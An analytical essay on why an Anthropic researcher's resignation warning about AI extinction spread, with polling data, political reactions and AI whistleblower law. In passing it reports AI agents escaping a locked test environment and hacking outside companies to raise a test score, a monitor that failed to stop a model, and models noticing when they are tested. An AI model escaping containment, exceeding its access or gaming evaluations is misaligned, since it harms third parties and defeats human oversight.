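Amodei's agreement came much too late to have started the post's spread. He told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but by that morning the post already had 169 million views. Mills published the equity story as a scoop after the post had reached 115 million views, so it can account for at most a third of the views the post had by 13 September. The story may still have made people trust Coxon more, because he could say that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

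The three colleagues replied early enough to have helped the thread spread. paddo thinks their replies were the main cause, arguing that the thread went viral "because the building confirmed it". That could be right, but the thread may equally have been spreading fast already, which would explain why senior colleagues felt they had to respond. The post's view count when Hubinger replied, which X presumably has, would help to decide between these explanations.

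The press coverage came first. The timing of the Wall Street Journal's article suggests an embargo, in which a reporter gets a story in advance and agrees when to publish it. Forlini adds that Coxon began a media tour the same day. Anyone who wants the public to hear a warning has reason to call a newspaper first, and doing so has no bearing on whether the warning is true, though some sceptics treated the publicity effort as suspicious.

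### What earlier warnings also had

The order of events can't show which of the conditions in place before Coxon posted made the warning spread. Comparing it with earlier warnings helps a little, because several had one of the same advantages but far less effect.

Prominent press coverage doesn't seem to be enough to explain why Coxon's warning spread. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, explained his departure from Google to the New York Times in 2023. Kokotajlo and his fellow signers had an article in the same paper in June 2024, and the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig published her resignation there in the week that Sharma left. None of these stories set off a comparable reaction. Giving up money doesn't seem to be enough either, since Kokotajlo had expected to lose most of his family's wealth and Aschenbrenner gave up close to $1 million.

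Coxon's bluntness about extinction is a more plausible explanation. Lichtenberg calls Leike's thread "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which is too strong. Leike accused one company of neglecting safety, which a reader could take as a quarrel inside OpenAI, while Coxon told readers that they might die within a few years. Sharma sounded as alarmed as Coxon but was far less clear. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) quotes him saying that "the world is in peril", which he blamed on connected crises and not just on AI. *The Safety Exodus* describes his two-page letter as cryptic. Still, Hinton was blunt in 2023, when he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and Ball points out that such predictions go back at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

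By September, the public had also seen a new kind of incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic and OpenAI announced such escapes about a week apart, Huamani reports, and both paused some of their evaluations.

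Unlike Leike and Sharma, Coxon could cite these incidents as concrete examples without breaching confidentiality, because the companies had published them. Forlini thinks the Hugging Face attack showed people how AI could "go rogue" when many were already worried about jobs and data centres. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, also puts the response down to rising fear, and Ball suggests the thread was "a final straw".

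However, frightening news and support from inside the companies weren't enough on their own. More than a thousand staff at the leading AI companies, including some of their most senior scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It made the news, but Lichtenberg lists it among the earlier episodes that never had Coxon's impact. The letter was mild in tone and had no single author whose story people could follow.

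Coxon therefore had more advantages at once than anyone before him, though none was wholly new. That may be enough to explain the gap, because small advantages can add up to a huge difference in reach. Suppose a post gets 1 million views from followers and early press, and every 100 views lead to another 84 through reposts, news stories and recommendations. Those 84 lead to about 71 more, and so on, until the total is a little over 6 million, close to Leike's. If every 100 views lead to 99.4 more instead, the total is about 167 million, close to Coxon's. An 18 percent increase in the rate at which views lead to new ones therefore produces about 27 times as many views.

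So we don't need to find a cause that made Coxon 28 times as convincing as Leike. The summer's incidents and the bluntness of Coxon's claim seem the most likely reasons that people new to the subject paid attention, and Hubinger's reply probably helped persuade reporters that this was more than one young man's opinion. But this is a judgement about a single case. We can rule out Amodei's remark and the equity story as causes of the initial spread, but we can't tell from the record how much each of the other factors contributed.

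### The demand for proof

Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, accepted that Coxon's thread was probably the first AI warning to become truly mainstream, but objected that it was vague and offered "no proof". Coxon did not identify a project that someone could shut down or a leader who should resign. He shared no emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring signs that they were losing control of the technology. Forlini concluded that the thread was more likely to create anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asked for specific instances of the negligence he alleged.

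Their criticism has considerable merit. To say that two named companies are "gambling with our lives" is to accuse them of recklessness, and an accuser should normally give some evidence. If an engineer left an airline and said only that its planes could crash, inspectors wouldn't know what to check, and the airline couldn't clear itself because nobody had said what it did wrong. If such statements get enormous attention, future insiders will have less reason to do the harder and riskier work of documenting what they saw.

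Coxon admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which makes this problem worse because he has no such incident to support his charge against the company. He was more concrete when he told Mills that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can examine that claim, but it describes a difficulty with the technology, not misconduct by Anthropic.

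Confidentiality excuses only part of what Forlini found missing. Coxon couldn't safely have published internal emails or screenshots, but he could have backed a particular bill or explained how a ban on improving models might work. Forlini is slightly unfair on this point, since Coxon did raise the possibility of a temporary ban, though only in half a sentence.

### What colleagues could confirm

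The best reply to Forlini and Lorenz is that Coxon's central claim didn't need documents. He said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". People who work at Anthropic can say whether they believe this, even though no screenshot can prove that a future system will be lethal. Three of them backed his account within hours.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it wasn't clear the company was heading towards one. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Marks also agreed with it.

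Such corroboration was rare. Unlike the serving OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter anonymously, Hubinger and his colleagues used their names while still working for the company Coxon had just accused. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is especially valuable because he runs the relevant research and the remark reflects badly on his own work. It is also much easier to dispute than "gambling with our lives", since Anthropic could contradict it by publishing a plan.

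paddo relays a suggestion by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that this was a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves voice it once others do. Suppose ten employees share Coxon's fear. One will say so publicly if one other person has, another if two have, another if three have, and so on. A single resignation can then bring out all ten, though the day before they had all seemed content. This probably describes some of the replies, but it can't be the whole explanation, because hundreds of AI company staff had already put their names to a public warning in July.

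The replies don't show how common the belief is. Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", and three safety researchers from one company are a small and unrepresentative sample of them. If a company employed 1,000 researchers and only 5 percent of them thought AI might kill everyone, 50 people could still have written such replies. Those who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have preferred not to argue with a former colleague in front of millions of people.

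But the colleagues did not confirm everything in the thread. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. He could speak only for his own beliefs, not for what executives at two companies say in private. Coxon and Hubinger also used different time frames, the end of the decade and the next ten years. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10 percent over ten years and the same every year, it would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. The phrase "could kill us all" is vague enough to fit either 4 percent or 90 percent.

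A sincere belief is weaker evidence than a measurement. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and his colleagues' agreement is hardly independent of it. Ball complains that most of the coverage assumed that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best". He has a point, because building language models doesn't make someone a tested forecaster of human extinction. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", which adds a distinguished scientist's opinion but no new observation.

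Even so, people who demand documentary proof miss part of Coxon's complaint. He objected that companies were knowingly building something their own staff thought might kill everyone. The main evidence for that charge is what the companies and their staff say openly, and a leaked email would add little. Amodei's response supports this reading. He mostly agreed with Coxon about the danger, but in his essay he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought a temporary halt to improvements might be necessary, and that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". They differ over what a responsible company should do about a risk they both acknowledge, and internal Anthropic documents would not settle that.

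Lorenz's objection still holds for the rest of the thread. If executives mislead the press about their fears, as Coxon wrote, somebody should say which executives and what they said.

### The July letter and Robinson's resignation

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were less specific than Coxon in most respects. They warned of "a real risk" that, once AI began to automate AI research, progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems it produced. They didn't mention extinction, accuse a company or describe an incident. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they didn't ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became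 necessary.

That restraint probably helped them gather names. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by early August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who has otherwise said little in public about the dangers he saw at OpenAI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Someone who privately favors slowing down learns from such a letter that many competitors do too. The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread among AI staff, but not that most of them share Coxon's fear of imminent extinction.

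David Robinson gave the most detailed of these warnings. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for a dozen launches, so he knew far more than Coxon about how OpenAI checks its models.

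Much of Robinson's essay is still judgement. He wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken", and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". But he also gave a reason that people can dispute. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable.

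Robinson backed this up with checkable claims, set out in 新智元's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He wrote that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. An auditor could compare the times of the alarm and the shutdown, and OpenAI could answer the point about experience by naming someone it had hired from either industry.

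According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That reply is at least relevant to the failure Robinson described, unlike the general statements about its track record that OpenAI used in 2024. Robinson was free to mention the two-and-a-half-hour delay if OpenAI had already disclosed it, but otherwise he risked breaching his confidentiality duty, a risk Coxon avoided.

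An essay in the Atlantic has no public view count, so nobody can measure Robinson's reach on the same scale as Coxon's or Leike's. He was better informed and more precise than Coxon, and he too wrote after the summer's incidents. His essay got international coverage, but the headlines featured its most general ideas. Bloomberg's was about his call for nuclear-level safeguards, and Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quoted his verdict on OpenAI's method, but neither headline mentioned the two and a half hours.

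## Did the warnings change opinion or policy?

Public First, a London polling firm, began asking Americans about AI on 13 September 2026, five days after Coxon resigned. Other pollsters followed over the next four weeks, and most of their results look alarming. But we can't tell whether opinion changed without knowing what people thought before the warnings, and few of these pollsters had asked the same question earlier.

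### What Americans told pollsters in September

Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico until 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. Together these make up the 63 percent that appeared in headlines. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" overstates the result, because the most common answer among the 63 percent was "moderate".

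In an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults for Reuters over the four days to 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The margin of error was 3 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

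On 30 September, Quinnipiac University also reported that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

The two 73 percent figures measure different things. Someone worried about scams or lost jobs could give the Reuters answer without thinking about extinction. Quinnipiac did ask about survival, but its wording, "could potentially", is easy to agree with, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might reasonably be somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own, which was the danger Coxon mostly warned about.

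### Why most earlier polls can't serve as a baseline

Much of this concern predates Coxon's thread. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

The difference between that 53 percent and Politico's 63 percent doesn't show that the warnings added ten points, because the pollsters asked different questions. YouGov asked how likely the outcome was, while Public First asked how large the risk was. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a bit over 10 percent could call that a significant risk without calling it likely. SmarterArticles makes a similar comparison when it says that the belief "rose on cue". The Yahoo survey also found that 63 percent of people thought AI would probably advance beyond human control,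 and comparing that figure with Politico's would suggest no change at all.

Polls with similar questions can get very different answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the Yahoo figure from seven months earlier. The fear is unlikely to have halved, since other surveys found Americans turning against AI over that period. The wording, the choice of answers and the restriction to registered voters probably explain most of the gap. If those can produce a 26-point difference, a ten-point difference tells us very little about Coxon.

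Polls on the pace of development are just as easy to misread. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the figure at 64 percent in October, but that poll was by AP-NORC. Because the pollsters differ, the lower figure is weak evidence that the September warnings calmed people down.

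Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found just under two-thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Public First found 48 percent for a pause and 31 percent for carrying on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. People who would choose a pause over full speed may well choose slowing down if they can. These figures therefore don't show how many Americans agreed with Coxon about a temporary ban, or whether he had persuaded any of them.

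### The questions that pollsters repeated

Comparisons are more reliable when one pollster asks the same question twice, as Reuters/Ipsos, Quinnipiac and, over a longer period, YouGov did. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier figure, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives both YouGov figures.

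| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | +19 |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | −1 |

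Only the Reuters/Ipsos increase covers just a few weeks around the resignation, and it is small enough to be chance. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. Quinnipiac called its result "little changed". Its big increase, of 11 points, came between April 2025 and March.

YouGov's question is the closest to what Coxon wrote about, but three years is far too long to isolate the effect of a thread posted in one week. The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. Public First found a smaller gap than YouGov's split between liberals and conservatives, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. On another question, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent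 of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious.

The warnings may still have had an effect that the polls missed. The two questions with a recent baseline were about society and daily life, and a person could start to take extinction seriously without changing their answer to either. The polls were also too small to reliably detect a one-point change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one on an evenly divided question, a pollster would need two random samples of about 39,000 people each. One percent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, so Coxon could have changed millions of minds without any of these polls detecting it.

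### Too many causes in one week

Even a clear jump in concern would be hard to attribute to Coxon. Between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls, Hubinger gave his estimate, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it. News about the Hugging Face attack was also still coming out. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry too, and put it in the context of "a series of warnings" rather than one resignation.

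Public First's poll, the earliest of these, began the day after Amodei's essay came out, so all of them measured opinion after both the essay and the resignation.

Two poll questions came close to asking about Coxon. Ipsos found that 69 percent of people had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but that story was about Amodei and Altman. Public First asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean it. About half of people thought they did, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. This is relevant to Coxon's claim that the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt", but it doesn't show whether people believed Coxon himself, or whether those who thought the leaders were sincere also thought they were right.

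Quinnipiac found that 24 percent of Americans have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of the public thinks these leaders are sincere about the danger without trusting them in general. That is reasonable, because a chief executive who calls their company's product dangerous seems to be speaking against their own interest.

Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with those who hadn't would not show whether he changed their opinions, because people who follow AI news closely were more likely to come across the thread and may already have been more worried. If 60 percent of those who had heard of him saw a serious risk, compared with 45 percent of those who hadn't, the 15-point gap might have existed before the thread appeared. It would be much better to question the same people before and after, but a pollster would need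 luck to have polled them beforehand, since nobody outside the companies and a few newsrooms knew that the resignation was coming.

### Opinion after May 2024

Leike's thread and Piper's articles seem to have affected general opinion even less. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI improved over two years that included the summer of 2024, then cooled in 2026. The survey is annual and asks about AI broadly, so it could easily have missed a brief reaction, or one that only affected people's view of OpenAI, but it does rule out a lasting turn against AI at that point.

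Gallup also published the 2026 result before Coxon resigned, so Americans, particularly young adults, had already started to sour on AI. Gallup links part of the change to jobs.

Concern about extinction may not have mattered much politically anyway. In the poll that Jain describes, just 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction had other priorities. They may still care about it but think that they can do nothing about AI, whereas they can vote on the price of healthcare. A politician looking at these numbers would still see few votes to win by acting on AI.

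Jain's poll predates the September warnings, so the priority could have risen since. SmarterArticles argues that it didn't, and that people grew more afraid without changing their behavior. Its most vivid evidence is a London march against AI that drew about 300 people, but the march was in February, so it isn't evidence of how people reacted in September.

### What politicians did with the alarm

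Politicians quickly used Coxon's resignation. The next morning, Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who remarked that most "tech geeks" don't resign because what they are building could end humanity. His argument relied on the resignation itself and needed no details from inside Anthropic. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

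The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced models, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. Coxon can't have inspired the bill, though he may have brought it more attention. SmarterArticles dates their announcement of it to 3 September, five days before he resigned, although they didn't formally unveil it until 23 September.

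By contrast, when a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any", and added that his worry was failing to win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said wouldn't happen, and soon after that he called the fear of extinction a hoax.

Lange noted on 22 September that little had come of calls for federal action from people as far apart politically as Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon. The House was in recess until November, so it could hardly have acted quickly whatever its members thought. Both parties also had something to gain from the issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that few people thought either party had an advantage on it, that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67 percent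 disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

### What they did with the exit agreements

The discovery of OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 led to much more concrete results, most of which came from the company before any lawmaker got involved. OpenAI dropped the worst terms within a week of Piper's first article. Two months later, Schatz and four other senators asked Altman a yes-or-no question about whether the company would refuse to enforce its non-disparagement agreements. Grassley wrote separately, and the following year he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

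Specificity probably helped a lot, though it is too simple to conclude that specific revelations move policy and vague warnings don't. A senator who reads a contract knows which clause to object to and can check later whether the company removed it. Reading that Anthropic is "gambling with our lives" gives a senator a motive to act, but the senator still has to work out what to demand.

The two requests also differed greatly in cost. Deleting a clause cost OpenAI almost nothing and ended a week of terrible press, whereas a pause in AI development could cost the companies many billions of dollars and, in Trump's view, give China an advantage. The senators' letter to Altman, for example, also asked whether OpenAI would honor its compute pledge, which was a specific request too but far more expensive to meet. OpenAI had already disbanded the team it had promised the compute to.

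Detailed testimony hasn't reliably produced laws either. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and asked Congress to require outside testing. Two years later, Van Hollen was still calling for a testing regime. We can't tell how much more Coxon would have achieved with a document in hand, because there are so few cases and it is hard to separate the effect of a warning's specificity from the effect of what the insider sacrificed to give it.

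### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the effects of vagueness and of gag clauses by changing only the message. Participants would read a resignation statement from a researcher at an invented company, so that their opinions of OpenAI don't affect their responses. The researcher's job title, length of service and financial sacrifice would be the same in every version.

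Some participants would read a vague warning, for example that the company no longer takes safety testing seriously. An equal number would read that in March the company stopped a ten-day test of its new model after three days. The two texts should be equally long and equally alarmed in tone, and the study should use several incidents in case one is unusually striking. A random half of each group would also learn that the researcher who wrote the warning had signed an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. A separate group would read an ordinary farewell with no warning, to show what people think of the company by default.

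Afterwards, participants would estimate the probability that the company has serious safety failings. The averages below are invented to show how the researchers would interpret the result. Suppose the group that read the ordinary farewell gives an average estimate of 40%.

| | Agreement not mentioned | Agreement disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | 45 | 53 |
| Specific warning | 60 | 63 |

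Here, including details adds 15 points when nobody mentions the agreement. Disclosing the agreement adds 3 points to the specific warning, presumably because people think worse of a company that silences its staff. It adds 8 points to the vague warning, and the 5-point difference shows how far people excuse missing details when they know the speaker was bound by the agreement.

That last effect is the hardest to measure. If individual answers vary by about 25 points around the average, the researchers would need around 200 people in each of the four warning groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point advantage for details overall. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two differences, they would need nearly 800 in each, or about 3,900 people including the fifth group. That is less than twice the size of the Politico poll, so the cost isn't prohibitive.

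The researchers should ask separately about trust in the speaker, the chance of human extinction and support for a particular bill, because people may change their minds about one company but not about AI. They should repeat the questions a month later. They could also tell another group that the speaker was bound by a confidentiality duty instead of a non-disparagement clause, since the duty is a better excuse for leaving out an incident and participants may not see the difference.

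This study could help the next insider judge whether admitting to being bound by confidentiality makes up for giving no details. It couldn't measure how many people Coxon persuaded in September 2026, because they also heard from his colleagues, his chief executive and the president within a week. The researchers should repeat the study with legislative staff, who would have to draft any bill. If Petty and colleagues' results carry over, the staff will probably care more about the three-day test than about the person who reports it.

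## How can a bound insider say more?

In the invented example, the former employee saw a manager stop a ten-day safety test after three days, but could safely say only that they were afraid companies in a race would skip tests. They have lawful ways to say more, though the most useful details may reach only a government office.

### What an insider can add in public

An insider can start by disclosing which agreements they signed, whether they still own shares and who decides when they can sell them. Hilton and Barnes both disclosed their old non-disparagement clauses. Such disclosures help readers interpret what the person leaves out. If a former employee may criticise the company but not reveal its secrets, readers can be somewhat reassured by a lack of criticism but can infer very little if the person describes no incidents.

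Google DeepMind researchers drew attention to the restrictions in their contracts in November 2026 by asking the company to remove those clauses. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) describes a dispute over whether researchers can explain potential harms without fearing consequences at work. The public learned something about the contracts but did not learn what the researchers would say without the restrictions.

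Insiders can also point to public facts, as Adler did when he compared two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders can read the same documents, but an insider knows which sentences matter. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that took effect in January 2026, gives insiders more public material to cite because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework in the example commits the company to ten days of testing and the published safety report describes three, the former employee can quote both. If the report omits the length of the test, they can point out the omission but can't supply the number.

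A probability can convey how strong someone's private evidence is without describing it. Suppose informed outsiders put the chance of a serious accident at the company within two years at 10 percent. The insider used to agree with them, but now says 40 percent. The insider's odds have risen from 0.11 to 0.67, so they must think what they saw is about six times as likely at a company heading for an accident as at one that isn't.

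This works only if the insider really did start at 10 percent and isn't exaggerating. Forecasts about near-term events discourage exaggeration because other people can soon score them. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. An insider who thinks an event is 40 percent likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and 0.40 by saying 80 percent. Readers would need many such forecasts to judge an insider, and a forecast of human extinction is no use for this. A forecast about an unreleased product could also breach confidentiality by revealing the company's plans.

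### The letter of June 2024

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to let their staff say more. The letter set out four principles and was endorsed by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signers, matched the principles to different kinds of information.

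1. Companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity. This covers opinions and public facts.
2. Companies should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. This covers confidential information, which stays out of public view.
3. Companies should let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
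4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers agreed to use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted to remain free to go public until then.

The third principle's allowance for trade secrets matters most for vague warnings. Saunders defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety work that gives the company no competitive advantage. By his definition, the fact that a test lasted three days is confidential but not a trade secret, so the former employee could publish it. They might have to withhold the test log if it showed how the company trains or runs its model.

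The word "appropriately" is the weak point, because a company's lawyers could argue that almost any internal fact helps a rival. The fourth principle has a similar problem, since the company and its critics may disagree about whether a process is adequate. Saunders acknowledges that these are principles, not precise laws. He gives a fairly practical example in which a company promises to answer an employee's concern within 30 days. She hears nothing, and only then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible.

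### What the law protects in December 2026

The letter's signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch largely agree in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but it usually protects private-sector workers only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

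The table lists the rules that matter most to AI researchers. SB 53 has two rows because it protects more people when they report a violation than when they report a danger.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Anyone | Suspected violations of any law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
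| SB 53, dangers | Employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53, violations | All employees | Violations of SB 53 | Much the same |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, neglected dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
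| EU whistleblower rules | Current and former workers, contractors and others | Violations of the EU's AI Act | The employer and authorities; the public under certain conditions |

The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements was based on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC has enforced against privately held companies. But a cancelled safety test is not in itself a securities matter. It might become one if the company had told investors that it tested every model for ten days.

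The trade-secret immunity comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It would let the former employee give the test log to an official in confidence without liability under trade-secret law, if the sole purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't cover giving the log to a newspaper or reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal. Katyal argues for whistleblower protection as a way to counter corporate secrecy, but this law protects only disclosures made in confidence.

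SB 53 is more directly useful. The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids AI developers to retaliate against covered employees who report certain dangers, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

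The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. Leike's job at OpenAI would probably have qualified, but Coxon's work on pretraining probably wouldn't. Early drafts protected any employee or contractor, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also find the protections too weak as written, though they think the state could fix much of this through how it interprets the law.

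The word "illusion" in the headline is too harsh, because all employees can report violations of SB 53. Large developers have to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so stopping a test early may be a violation if the framework promised ten days of testing. An employee could report that without having to predict fifty deaths. This answers part of the letter's complaint, since some conduct that was worrying but legal in 2024 is now illegal in California.

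The public would still learn very little. SB 53, in the text published by the law firm Sidley, exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, using only anonymised and aggregated information. A reader might learn that several people reported a danger, but not which company they worked for.

### The federal bill and the European rules

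Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect more people and more kinds of report. Current and former employees and contractors could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, which is almost exactly what Saunders described to the Senate.

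Someone fired for making such a report could get their job back, along with double their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into arbitration first. The bill takes its burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

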